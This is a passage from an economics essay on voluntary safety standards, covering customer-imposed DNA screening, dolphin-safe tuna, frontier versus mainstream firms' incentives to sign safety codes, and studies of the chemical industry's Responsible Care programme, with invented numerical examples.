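To see how, suppose that any disaster in the example above would also lead to a backlash that destroyed 1,000 of value. The next table gives the level of precaution that is best for society and the level customers choose, depending on how much of that value is theirs. (The example simply adds the lost value to the other expected costs. The full model combines them differently, but the pattern is the same.)

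| Situation | Best for society | Customers who keep a quarter of the value | Customers who keep all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts recover 800, no backlash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Courts recover 200, no backlash | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Courts recover 800, backlash | 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Courts recover 200, backlash | 5 | 2 | 3.9 |

If customers keep a quarter and courts recover only 200, the prospect of backlash raises the level they choose from 1 to 2. It also raises the best level from 3 to 5, because society now has more to lose. Backlash makes matters worse in the sense that the gap between the two levels grows from 2 to 3. But the chance of a disaster falls from one in two to one in three, so somebody who cared only about preventing attacks would welcome the threat of backlash.

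The fourth proposition also fails in some cases. The draft argues for it by noting that weak liability and backlash each lead customers to choose too little precaution, but this does not prove that the two together are worse than weak liability alone. Customers who keep all the value raise their precaution from 1 to 3.9 when backlash threatens, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.1. In this example, backlash widens the gap only if customers keep less than 60% of the value. The more modest claim that backlash does not fully replace liability holds throughout the table, since no group of customers reaches 5 when courts are weak.

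These four results assume that all customers are identical and therefore agree at once on a rule for every supplier. If each customer could set precautions only for its own supplier, it would pay their full cost through a higher price but share the protection from backlash with every other customer. Most customers would then be tempted to free-ride.

### How a few customers can bind an industry

Real customers differ in what they want. Rearranging the condition for the best r gives, for each customer,

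[σηW − R] ÷ ∂R/∂p = (τ ÷ dτ/dr) × ∂p/∂r,

and the right side is the same for everyone. If research costs consist only of what the customer pays for the input, ∂R/∂p is simply the amount it buys. The left side is then its expected profit per unit of input. According to the sixth proposition, a customer with more at stake wants a stricter standard than a smaller one only if this ratio is higher for it.

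In von Engelhardt and Maurer's example, a customer that buys x units has an x/(x + 1) chance of success. At a price of 1 per unit, a company that would earn 100 from a successful product buys 9 units and expects a profit of 81, or 9 per unit. One that would earn 25 buys 4 units and expects a profit of 16, or 4 per unit. The larger company therefore accepts a higher price for the sake of safety. But a company that bought huge quantities of DNA for a small profit per unit would be sensitive to any price increase and might well prefer a weak standard despite its size.

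A large customer that wants a strict standard can refuse to buy from any supplier that does not apply the standard to all its sales. Von Engelhardt and Maurer call this a single homing clause. They report that the US government used its purchasing power in a similar way to make Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, a foreign manufacturer, screen customers company-wide.

The clause makes sense for dual-use products because a terrorist can order from whichever supplier checks least, and the backlash would hit every customer. A customer that prefers the weak standard has no matching reason to object when others insist on a strict one, and even benefits from their caution. The clause would make little sense for ordinary quality, because a company that buys good steel does not care whether the mill also sells bad steel to someone else.

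Whether strict customers can impose their standard on the whole market depends mostly on suppliers' fixed costs, such as equipment, research and trained staff. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of 60 a year and earns 1 on each order above the cost of filling it, so it needs 60 orders a year to survive. Customers place 400 orders a year, and 350 of these come from customers who insist on the strict standard. The other 50 orders are too few to keep even one careless supplier in business, so the customers who place them must accept DNA from careful suppliers or do without.

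So the customers do not have to be unanimous. In this example, any group with more than 85% of the orders can set the standard for everyone. Maurer regards this as the crucial result of the formal models. Once support for the stricter standard passes some threshold, which varies with the structure of the market, opposition from the remaining anchor customers no longer matters, because their orders cannot cover even one supplier's fixed costs.

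Malicious buyers lower the threshold. In most industries the risk of accidents grows with output, like a variable cost. A company that makes twice as many chemicals has roughly twice as many chances to spill them. But a terrorist group needs to obtain dangerous DNA only once, so a supplier takes on the risk as soon as it offers DNA for sale. That risk is a fixed cost, the same whether the supplier fills ten orders a year or ten thousand.

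If that risk adds 20 a year to a supplier's fixed costs, the supplier needs 80 orders, and customers with just over 80% of demand can impose their standard on the whole industry. The only careless supplier would be worse off, because malicious buyers who knew about it would all go there. If its expected damages rose to 60, it would need 120 orders, and customers with a little over 70% of demand could exclude it.

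That is the reasoning behind the seventh proposition, that big customers *may* be able to impose their preferred standard on the whole industry. The draft demonstrates it with a graph of one case, in which a supplier switches to the weak standard and, by assumption, replaces every order it loses. The supplier still fails, because the higher risk of disaster means it would have to sell more than before to break even. The graph shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is, although the draft's conclusion suggests that it is common.

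Strict customers have more difficulty driving out a careless supplier in a larger market. If the supplier needs 60 orders a year to survive, they must control more than 85% of demand when customers place 400 orders a year, and more than 98.5% when customers place 4,000. Their power is therefore greatest in a market that can support only a few suppliers. Gene synthesis has many small suppliers, so it looks more like a market with room for a careless one.

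The dissenting customers can also pay extra. If the holders of those last 50 orders paid a margin of 1.2 instead of 1, they could keep a supplier in business, and they would do so if the strict standard added more than 0.2 to the price of an order. Cheap precautions are therefore much easier to impose than expensive ones.

The risk of a malicious buyer is a fixed cost for a supplier only if the supplier expects to pay for the harm. When liability is too weak to make a judgment-proof start-up careful, the start-up's customers also have less leverage over it.

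### Dolphin-safe tuna and less successful standards

The clearest case of customers binding an industry comes from tuna fishing. In the 1980s, newspapers began to report that tuna fishermen were killing large numbers of dolphins. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, feared that consumers would stop buying tuna for good. According to Maurer, the company worked out a dolphin-safe standard with Earth Island, an environmental group, and announced that it would buy only tuna that met the standard. Its competitors Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee adopted identical policies almost immediately.

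The three companies sold 84% of the canned tuna in the United States and nearly half of the world's. For suppliers, following the stricter rule for all buyers was cheaper than running separate operations for those who did not care about dolphins. Twenty years later, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined the scheme and were paying Earth Island to inspect canneries, docks and fishing vessels. By 2007, fishing killed 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000.

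The US government helped by applying diplomatic pressure and passing a law that created an official standard. Maurer thinks this made relatively little difference, because fishing practices do not seem to have changed after the World Trade Organization ruled against the official standard in 2012. This is fair evidence that the private scheme could survive without the law, but weaker evidence that the scheme would have spread so far without it.

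Large customers had a harder time imposing standards on timber suppliers. After governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect tropical forests in 1992, environmentalists set up the Forest Stewardship Council and tried to shame retailers into buying certified wood. Home Depot announced in 1999 that it intended to move to certified suppliers, and other home improvement chains followed. By 2002, companies with about a quarter of the American market had said they preferred certified wood. But homebuilders, who compete more fiercely, kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price available. Timber producers also founded a rival scheme with looser rules that now covers about twice as much forest as the original. Roughly a tenth of the world's forests fell under at least one of the standards when Maurer wrote.

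In 2004, a group that included Kraft, Nestlé and Sara Lee agreed on a minimum standard for coffee growers. Growers feared that the companies would not buy enough of their coffee to justify the cost of meeting the standard. They seem to have been right, since the companies' demand for compliant coffee was only about a fifth of the supply. Maurer warns that growers may stop complying.

The contrast fits the idea of a threshold, since buyers with 84% of a national market changed an industry, while buyers with a quarter of one left plenty of room for suppliers who ignored them. These cases don't test the theory independently, though, because Maurer built it from them and from cases in fisheries, food and DNA. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) offers some support. It examines six cases, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic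 engineering, and lists support from gatekeepers, such as scientific journals and large consumer-facing firms, among the factors that seem to make self-governance more likely, though six cases are too few to establish much more than that.

Standards for protecting dolphins from tuna fishing were also easier to write and check than standards for DNA screening. The tuna rules fitted on a single sheet of paper, and an observer on a boat could count dead dolphins, but nobody can count the attacks that a screening rule has prevented.

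### Whether customers care, and whether they check

A customer that can demand safety still needs a reason to do so. In the model, the reasons are a lower price and fear of backlash, and Maurer adds pressure from consumers. When a few large companies dominate a market, they often compete on social responsibility and other things instead of price. Because prices are similar, shoppers can switch brands quickly, so companies worry about their market share. Maurer compares these shoppers to an electorate and notes that about as many Americans regularly shop at Target as vote in midterm elections.

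Imposing standards on suppliers works for tuna because the company that buys the fish puts its name on the tin. It probably works less well for DNA, because patients don't know which supplier a drug company used, or even that it used one. A drug company might still worry about its reputation if its supplier had sold DNA to terrorists. But that has never happened, and without that worry the company's only reason to impose standards is its own view of the risk or its managers' convictions. Von Engelhardt and Maurer acknowledge that employees, executives or shareholders sometimes push firms to pursue unprofitable social goals.

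Customers should be better inspectors than auditors hired by the supplier. An outside auditor can make a quick profit by quietly cutting back on inspections while still collecting fees. Maurer argues that a customer that does its own checking gains nothing when a supplier cheats and stands to lose market share when the cheating comes out. He adds that executives often disagree about how much priority to give enforcement, though they sometimes agree to drop a supplier that breaks the rules.

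His argument is strongest where cheating gets exposed. Journalists can film a sweatshop or a net full of dolphins, but if a DNA supplier skips its checks, people may never find out. Its customers could easily accept a certificate without verifying that the supplier does the checks.

Customers may also want their suppliers to be careful but know little about which precautions work or what they cost. European supermarkets dealt with this by giving suppliers roughly equal power in the bodies that set food standards. In very technical fields, customers may leave the content of the standard entirely to suppliers, as AstraZeneca did when it wanted DNA companies to regulate themselves but would not endorse any particular level of effort. Suppliers then decide how strict the standard is, and may take their competitors into account when they do.

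### Standards that keep competitors out

In the fifth proposition, established suppliers propose a weak standard to keep newcomers out. People usually suspect large companies of the opposite strategy, favouring strict rules that small competitors cannot afford.

The reasoning again depends on treating risk as a fixed cost. Under a weak standard, every supplier faces large expected damages, however little it sells. Only a large supplier can spread that cost over many orders. A strict standard reduces the expected damages, so smaller suppliers can survive.

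If output can vary, then with the earlier figures and damages of 800, a supplier's average cost is lowest at about 14 units under the weak standard (r = 1) and about 6 units under the strict one (r = 3). Suppliers in the model sell at marginal cost, so they lose money below that scale. A newcomer able to sell only 8 units could therefore make a profit under the strict standard but not under the weak one.

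A customer that cannot judge its suppliers' costs can learn something about them from which firms support a strict standard. A newcomer would not propose one unless it expected to make money under it. If newcomers support strict rules and established firms say the rules are too expensive, the customer can reasonably conclude that they are affordable. Von Engelhardt and Maurer go further and say that customers should almost always choose the strictest standard on offer, partly because the extra competition will lower prices.

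The draft has a note in place of the formal proof. According to its abstract, established suppliers may deter entry with a *high* standard, which contradicts the proposition. The same claim appears in the abstract of another version, which the pair presented at a conference in Göttingen the same year.

Either strategy could work, depending on what the precautions cost. Under the draft's cost formula, ½x²r, precautions cost more the more a supplier sells, and nothing if it sells nothing, so a strict standard is hardest on large firms. But if every supplier had to buy the same software and hire a specialist before filling its first order, a strict standard would add a fixed cost. It would then help newcomers only if it reduced their expected damages by more than that cost, and would otherwise hurt them. It would probably hurt a judgment-proof newcomer, whose expected damages are small to begin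 with.

After the mad cow disease scandals of the 1990s, European supermarkets imposed safety rules on their suppliers. Maurer reports that the rules were burdensome enough to push many small farmers out of the market. Hovde and colleagues are more hopeful about DNA screening, where they think uniform standards prevent established firms from capturing the rules. They also mention that compliance could be tailored to different business models, which would keep fixed costs down for small suppliers.

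As the fifth proposition predicts, newer European DNA suppliers backed a stricter standard than the established American ones did. But von Engelhardt and Maurer also suggest a simpler explanation. Compliance costs grow with a company's revenue, while the chief executive's pay grows more slowly than the company. An executive with strong views about safety can therefore act on them at lower cost in a small firm, whether or not doing so helps the firm against larger competitors.

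A shared standard can also restrain competition among the firms that adopt it. Von Engelhardt and Maurer describe a model by Devon Garvie in which electricity companies first agree on a pollution standard and then decide separately how much to produce. The agreement leads them to produce less and earn more, so customers pay for the cleaner air through higher prices. Firms may also write a standard to defeat a stricter one. Von Engelhardt and Maurer cite one account that the forestry, fishing, clothing and coffee industries all created their own standards to stop activists' stricter ones from becoming dominant.

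Courts have long worried about such motives. During the Great Depression, American garment manufacturers set up bodies to punish small shops for breaches of "business ethics", and in 1941 the Supreme Court condemned these bodies as "extra-judicial tribunals". Maurer thinks judges should be suspicious of agreements that impose fees that affect prices, or that favour particular firms by regulating particular technologies. He thinks they should accept a neutral goal, such as killing fewer dolphins, if each firm may choose how to meet it. American law does not yet draw the line this clearly, and he believes the uncertainty discourages large customers who would otherwise support self-regulation.

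## Why firms with mainstream products find safety codes cheaper

Firms differ in how much of their profit comes from work a safety code would restrict. Mainstream applications, such as making short, harmless genes for university laboratories, are established uses whose risks people understand fairly well. Frontier applications, such as building whole viruses for vaccine research or training the most capable AI models, are uses or lines of research at the limit of what the technology can do, where people understand the risks least. A mainstream firm earns nearly all its profit from mainstream applications, while a frontier firm depends heavily on frontier ones.

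A code that restricts frontier work costs a mainstream firm little. It also helps protect the firm, because a disaster at the frontier could cause a backlash that destroys the mainstream firm's profit too. A frontier firm faces the same risk but has to give up part of its main business to reduce it.

### The break-even share

Suppose ten firms each earn a profit of 100 a year. Following a safety code costs a firm 1 a year for paperwork and inspections, plus half its profit from work the code restricts. If all ten follow the code, the yearly chance of a disaster falls from 4% to 2%. A disaster costs every firm 200, whichever firm caused it, so the code is worth 2% × 200 = 4 a year to each firm.

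A firm that earns s% of its profit from restricted work pays 1 + s/2. It breaks even at s = 6, where 1 + s/2 = 4.

| Share of profit from restricted work | Cost of following the code | Benefit if all ten follow it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 11 | 4 | −7 |
| 40% | 21 | 4 | −17 |

All the firms in the table agree about the size of the risk and would lose the same amount in a disaster, but they would vote differently on the code. A firm's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that its managers take the danger less seriously than managers at other firms do.

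The break-even share depends a lot on how the code treats dangerous work. If firms could continue that work under precautions that took a tenth of its profit instead of half, the firm with a 40% share would pay 5 instead of 21, and the break-even share would rise to 30%. A frontier firm might therefore agree to precautions even if it would never agree to a near-ban.

Firms are still tempted to free-ride when following the code costs them little. If each of the ten firms contributes equally to the risk, one that follows the code alone lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 to it. Following the code would cost even a firm with no restricted work 1, so none would start alone.

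Firms also have a reason to leave once the code exists. A firm with a 2% share would save 2 by leaving and lose 0.4 in protection, so any penalty above 1.6 would keep it in. The firm with a 40% share would stay only if the penalty were above 20.6. A trade association that can do little more than expel members publicly might keep its mainstream members but probably not its frontier ones.

### Its roots in synthetic biology

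Parts of this argument appear in early writing on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed DNA. In a 2006 white paper, Maurer, Keith Lucas and Starr Terrell proposed that synthetic biologists stop buying from any gene synthesis company that did not screen its orders by January 2007. In a comment on OpenWetWare's wiki page about the proposal, *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions*, Maurer explains that he wanted to close a loophole that let a few companies gain a competitive advantage by skipping procedures that most of the industry already followed.

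Maurer contrasted firms that follow a procedure with firms that skip it, whatever they sell, and did not compare how much business each would lose. Others who commented on the proposal asked what fraction of DNA orders the biologists controlled. The share of orders a group of customers controls also determines whether it can impose a standard.

In *The economics of synthetic biology*, Henkel and Maurer (2007) asked which kind of market would supply plentiful, good and affordable standard genetic parts. They thought an early leader in this market might become steadily harder to displace, as Microsoft did in software. They also observed that academic scientists still controlled most of the field's projects and expertise, and so might be able to influence how the industry developed, but that this control would change.

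The point about timing also applies to safety codes. Before anyone earns money from a dangerous line of work, every firm's restricted share is zero and a code costs each firm only the paperwork. The best time to restrict the work may therefore be before it becomes profitable, although that is also when people know least about its risks.

The other half of the argument, that everyone suffers from a disaster, has more direct support. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr (2009) interviewed experts on synthetic biology and biological weapons for *What rough beast*. All the experts thought that misuse was very unlikely in the near future but that a single incident would devastate the field, possibly even if it did negligible harm. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* cites genetically modified food, chemical plants, nuclear power and deep-water oil drilling as industries where backlash led to unusually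 burdensome regulation.

But backlash can be selective. Europeans kept using insulin from genetically modified bacteria while many of them rejected genetically modified food. If a disaster at the frontier would cost a mainstream firm only 40 instead of 200, the code would be worth 0.8 to the firm. That is less than the cost of the paperwork, so even a firm that does none of the work the code restricts would refuse to join.

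A frontier firm may also have more to lose than in the example. Investors often value such a company for profits they expect many years from now, and a ban on its technology would eliminate those profits. If a disaster would cost the firm more than 1,050, cutting the risk by two percentage points would be worth more than the 21 it pays to follow the code. So the argument works best when the public does not distinguish one use of a technology from another. It also requires that the frontier firm's future not depend entirely on public acceptance.

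Profit-seeking DNA suppliers appeared to follow voluntary screening guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services partly because they turned away few customers, according to Oye (2012) in *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks*. Although they rejected virtually all orders from Iran and Pakistan, as well as customers in rich countries who had no research record at a recognised institution, senior managers at three major suppliers told him that the number of lost customers was low for now.

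Some customers complained when checks delayed their orders. The suppliers deflected the blame by citing the government's guidance as if it were a requirement. Delivery times also varied so much between firms that a delay for screening was hard to notice.

This roughly matches the example's prediction for firms with a small restricted share, but it is not a clean test. Oye did not compare these suppliers with others that would have lost a large part of their business. The managers also worried about lawsuits and bad publicity. One said that DNA suppliers lack the effective immunity that American gun makers have when someone misuses their products. Any of these worries might have been enough to make the suppliers screen.

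### When the most dangerous firm stays out

Suppose nine of the ten firms have a restricted share of 2% and the tenth, the frontier firm, has a share of 40%. The nine can gain from a code without the tenth if every firm contributes equally to the risk. But a code restricts work because it is dangerous, so the firm that does the most of it may well cause most of the risk. The table compares both cases. In the last column, each firm's contribution to the avoidable risk is proportional to its restricted work, and the frontier firm accounts for 69% of that risk.

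| Who follows the code | Chance of disaster if all firms contribute equally | Chance of disaster if risk follows restricted work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 4% |
| The nine mainstream firms | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| The frontier firm alone | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| All ten | 2% | 2% |

If risk depends on how much restricted work a firm does, a code that nine firms in ten have signed removes less than a third of the avoidable risk. The code is worth about 1.2 to each member but costs each 2, so members would be better off without it. They might still sign if it persuaded a legislature not to regulate them, and the public might mistake the list of signatories for protection.

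The firms that find a code cheapest to sign may therefore be those whose signatures matter least. The same figures imply that mainstream firms would most like a rule that binds only the frontier firm. Each of the nine mainstream firms would gain about 2.8 from such a rule at no cost, compared with a net gain of 2 from a code that binds all ten firms.

The nine mainstream firms could try paying the frontier firm to join. If everyone follows the code, the nine gain 18 in total and the frontier firm loses 17, so they could just cover its loss. With two frontier firms and eight mainstream ones, the mainstream firms would gain 16 in total and the frontier firms would lose 34, too much for the mainstream firms to cover from their gains. Paying firms to give up dangerous work might also encourage others to take it up.

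Mainstream firms can use their purchasing power to make a frontier firm follow the code if it needs their orders. This is less effective if the frontier firm's customers come to it specifically for the work the code restricts. Those customers would lose their supplier if the code succeeded, so they have little reason to threaten a boycott.

An insurer could charge the frontier firm more for staying outside the code, but only by as much as the code would reduce expected claims. In the last column of the table, the frontier firm's compliance lowers the chance of disaster by about 1.4 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2.8 to the firm, so it would need a premium cut of about 18 to cover the rest of the cost of complying. An insurer could offer that cut only on a policy that paid out at least 1,300 after a disaster, thirteen times the firm's yearly profit. Few firms would buy so much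 cover voluntarily, so insurance probably works only when a law requires it.

A law can bind the frontier firm directly. Mukunda and colleagues favoured binding rules for DNA synthesis partly because at least one major company did not screen its orders, which they called "an open secret" in the field. They also wanted international agreements, because customers can order from countries with weaker rules.

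Even a rule that every supplier follows may push dangerous work elsewhere. Oye noted that Iran and Pakistan, whose orders the suppliers refused, appeared to be building their own synthesis facilities. Amateurs the suppliers turned away might buy cheap machines once these became available. Some pharmaceutical companies already made their own DNA for speed and confidentiality, and Oye worried that their demand for good equipment would weaken a system that relied on a few large suppliers.

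### Other reasons to sign

The example leaves out some reasons a frontier firm may have to follow a code. The firm needs 17 a year from elsewhere to make up its loss. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* suggests that firms with private standards probably find it easier to attract and keep staff, and can perhaps resist demands for higher pay. If the frontier firm spent 170 a year on wages and its reputation for safety let it pay 10% less, the saving would cover the loss. Customers might also pay more, and a regulator who trusted the firm might approve its work sooner.

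A firm gains a reputational advantage by being safer than its competitors, and the advantage shrinks when they all sign the same code. Von Engelhardt and Maurer therefore rule it out as a reason to want an industry-wide standard. A frontier firm that cares about its reputation has more reason to write its own strict policy and advertise it. It might still sign an industry code if staff or customers treated a refusal as a bad sign.

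Mainstream firms may support a code because it hurts a rival. In the example, the code costs the frontier firm 20 in lost profit. Some of its customers may switch to a mainstream firm's safer product. If the mainstream firm gains a tenth of that profit, it recovers the 2 it spends on compliance, even if the code does nothing to prevent disasters.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biotechnology Flirts with the Regulators* accuses some biotechnology leaders of seeing regulation only as a way to restrict competition and increase profits. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that distrusts regulation generally, so its accusation is not strong evidence. But the incentive is real, and a firm can both fear a disaster and want to weaken a rival.

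Public statements do little to distinguish these motives, because a firm will say it cares about safety whatever its motive. Firms that share a technology but not a market are more informative. A company that makes enzymes for detergents, for example, does not compete with one that builds viruses. If the enzyme company still supports limits on virus work, and gives something up to get them, it is probably worried about backlash.

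How a firm treats its rivals' costs also indicates its motive for supporting a safety code. A firm that fears backlash wants its rivals to comply as cheaply as possible and has a reason to share its tools with them, while a firm that wants to handicap rivals would prefer rules that are expensive for them, including rules with no clear effect on safety. Oye reports that two consortia of DNA suppliers maintained software and databases for checking sequences and customers. This suggests that members were not mainly trying to raise one another's costs, but it is weak evidence of their attitude to firms outside the consortia.

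If a code collapses, a firm that followed it only from fear of backlash would gain just 0.4 from its precautions and should drop them. A firm that followed it to handicap a rival should drop them too. A firm that has built a reputation for safety with its staff and customers has a reason to continue, and may gain from being the only careful firm left.

It is harder to test whether the restricted share itself matters. Large companies tend to have more established products, but they also bear more of any damage to an industry's reputation and have more money for compliance staff. If they join codes more often, their size could be the reason. The most convincing evidence would come from following one company as its business changed, for example when a mainstream firm bought a frontier start-up. If its managers began to oppose restrictions they had supported a year earlier, and little else had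 changed, the cost argument would look strong. Internal documents about the lost sales would make it stronger.

### When frontier work becomes routine

A frontier firm can become willing to sign a safety code without giving up any dangerous work. Suppose it keeps earning 40 from restricted work but adds established products, and a disaster would still cost it twice its yearly profit. Following the code costs it 21, as before. Once its total profit passes 525, the two-percentage-point fall in the risk of disaster is worth more than 21. The firm would then have good reason to support a code it once opposed, including against newer firms in its former position.

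If demand for restricted work grows, a mainstream firm can start to lose by following a code that it may have helped to write. This happens if its restricted share rises from 2% to 10%, which raises its cost from 2 to 6. The managers who spoke to Oye expected to lose more customers as demand grew from developing countries, individuals and start-ups. Oye also expected more complaints about delays, because suppliers were filling orders faster and customers would be more likely to notice a few days of checking.

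Firms in that position will want to loosen the code, and sometimes this is justified, because some restrictions turn out to be unnecessary as people learn more about the work. In the example, the frontier firm would break even if the code restricted 6% of its work instead of 40%.

Work can become common before anyone has settled whether it is safe. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* describes how research moved so quickly that scientists were ready to begin human gene therapy and to release engineered organisms into the environment. Rules had previously prohibited both, and concerns about safety or ethics remained. If a code drops a restriction at that stage, it may be because more firms want to do the work, and more firms doing it would mean more chances for an accident.

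Some firms never become mainstream, because their business is to offer whatever is newest. When one kind of work becomes routine, competitors copy it and the profit moves to the next kind. A code that restricts a fixed list of activities gradually stops affecting such a firm, while one that always restricts the most advanced work keeps restricting part of its main business.

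## Statistical studies of who joins voluntary programmes and what they do

Economists have tested voluntary safety programmes most thoroughly in the American chemical industry. The industry has a code, Responsible Care, and since 1987 its larger plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year. Researchers can therefore compare firms that follow the code with firms that don't, which is rarely possible in other industries.

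### Bhopal and a code without penalties

The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in December 1984 killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. Americans were already losing confidence in the chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could do much about its reputation on its own.

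The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering emergencies, pollution, workers' safety and the handling of products. It specified which procedures members had to set up but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but King and Lenox note that a company could technically satisfy this rule by using less paper in its offices.

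Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had expelled nobody for breaking the code by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

Optimists thought peer pressure would be enough, because chief executives met regularly and few would want the worst record in the group. Members could also teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. Sceptics expected adverse selection, and little effort from members once they had joined.

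### Who joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its line of business and number of employees, and classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

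In 1990 only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, but they owned about a third of the plants. The table shows roughly how likely different firms were to be members, as implied by King and Lenox's estimates. Each row after the first describes a firm that is one standard deviation above average in the characteristic named and average in everything else.

| Firm | Chance of membership in 1990 |
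|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Dirtier than similar plants | 5% |
| Better-known name or brands | 5% |
| More concentrated on chemicals | 5% |
| In a dirtier part of the industry | 9% |
| Larger (about eight times as many employees) | 9% |

The results for size, fame and concentration on chemicals fit the theory of shared reputation, since such firms have more to lose from the industry's bad name. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which companies they had heard of.)

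Dirtier firms joined more often, which is evidence of adverse selection, though size had a larger effect on joining. There are other possible explanations. Dirty firms have the most to learn from other members, so some may have joined for help. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The problem did not get worse in the years King and Lenox studied. They found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990 and no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with it.

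Penalties may prevent adverse selection. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four American trade association programmes, including Responsible Care, and found adverse selection where the association did not punish members who broke the rules. The forest and paper industry's programme, whose sponsor had expelled members, did not attract dirtier firms in the same way. This agrees with the theory, but the programmes were in different industries and differed in more than their penalties. Paper companies, for instance, may face more pressure from customers.

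### Whether members cut their pollution

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. Relative to similar plants, however, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other firms between 1990 and 1996. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself before and after a change in membership, partly because few firms joined or left.

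King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the Responsible Care code began. From 1990 the yearly fall in non-members' emissions was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was about 2 points larger. They suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the code did some good that a comparison of members with non-members would miss, or even count against it.

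A harder problem is self-selection, since the firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Suppose a code adds 2 percentage points to each member's yearly cut in pollution. Without the code, 50 of an industry's 100 firms would cut pollution by 10% a year, and the other 50, which have older equipment, would cut it by 4%. The firms with older equipment are keener to join because they need the reputation it brings. If 35 of them join, along with 15 of the others, members cut pollution by 7.8% a year on average and non-members by 8.2%. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that the code slows members' progress, even though it speeds up every member's cuts.

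Economists try to solve this with an instrument, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its pollution. Suppose half the firms of each kind already belonged to the trade association, for its lobbying, when the code began.

| | Firms | Firms that join the code | Average fall in pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the association | 50 | 40 | 8.6% |
| Not in the association | 50 | 10 | 7.4% |

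The two groups have the same mix of old and new equipment, so the 1.2-point difference between them must come from the code. Membership is 80% in one group and 20% in the other, a gap of 60 percentage points. Dividing 1.2 by 0.6 gives the true effect, 2 points.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses earlier membership of the association and the circumstances of a company's other plants as instruments. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure in New Jersey, for example, the whole company has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure should not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if the instrument affects pollution by some other route, such as Dow's engineers applying in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments but cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

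The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, had a smaller main estimate, an increase of about 5% in pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Both versions indicate that the code did not noticeably reduce pollution. It is less certain that the code made pollution much worse, because the size of the increase depends on the sample and the method.

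In the earlier version, members' plants appeared to pollute roughly a quarter more per employee than comparable plants when the analysis did not use instruments. Most of this gap disappeared once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instruments to correct for self-selection. Firms that found pollution hard to reduce were apparently more likely to join, as in the invented example.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that the code had worse effects at cleaner plants than at dirtier ones, perhaps because the dirtiest could learn most from other members. But it clearly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants. They mention that a code might increase pollution because regulators watch members less closely, or because firms treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up, but they did not test either explanation.

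### A government programme and a threatened law

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme helped. The review *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) lists several studies that credit the programme with lower emissions, beginning with Khanna and Damon (1999). But Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that participants in several key industries did not reduce their emissions relative to other firms once she weighted the chemicals by their danger to health. Two studies by Vidovic and Khanna also found the programme ineffective.

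Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure pollution. King and Lenox weight chemicals by toxicity, so a plant that releases 10,000 pounds less isopropyl alcohol and 5 pounds more arsenic has increased its toxic emissions, although its total releases have fallen by 9,995 pounds. If a programme counts pounds, a firm that wants to look good has reason to start with the chemicals it releases in the largest amounts rather than the most dangerous ones.

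The results may also have been weak because the programme put little pressure on firms. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) observe that many voluntary programmes have a "stick" behind them. In Europe and Japan the stick is often the threat of stricter regulation, and for Responsible Care it was the disaster at Bhopal.

In their work on firms that restrain themselves to prevent a law, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the effect of the threat of regulation. They compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states and used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat. People who already belong to such a group can organise more easily, so firms in states with many members should face a greater threat. Maxwell and colleagues found that a greater threat, measured this way, led firms to reduce their releases.

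Because the test compares states, it does not depend on which firms chose to join a programme. But a state with many conservationists may also enforce its existing laws more strictly, or its firms may have customers and employees who care about pollution. The result is good evidence that firms respond to an organised public, but weaker evidence that they do so to prevent a new law.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

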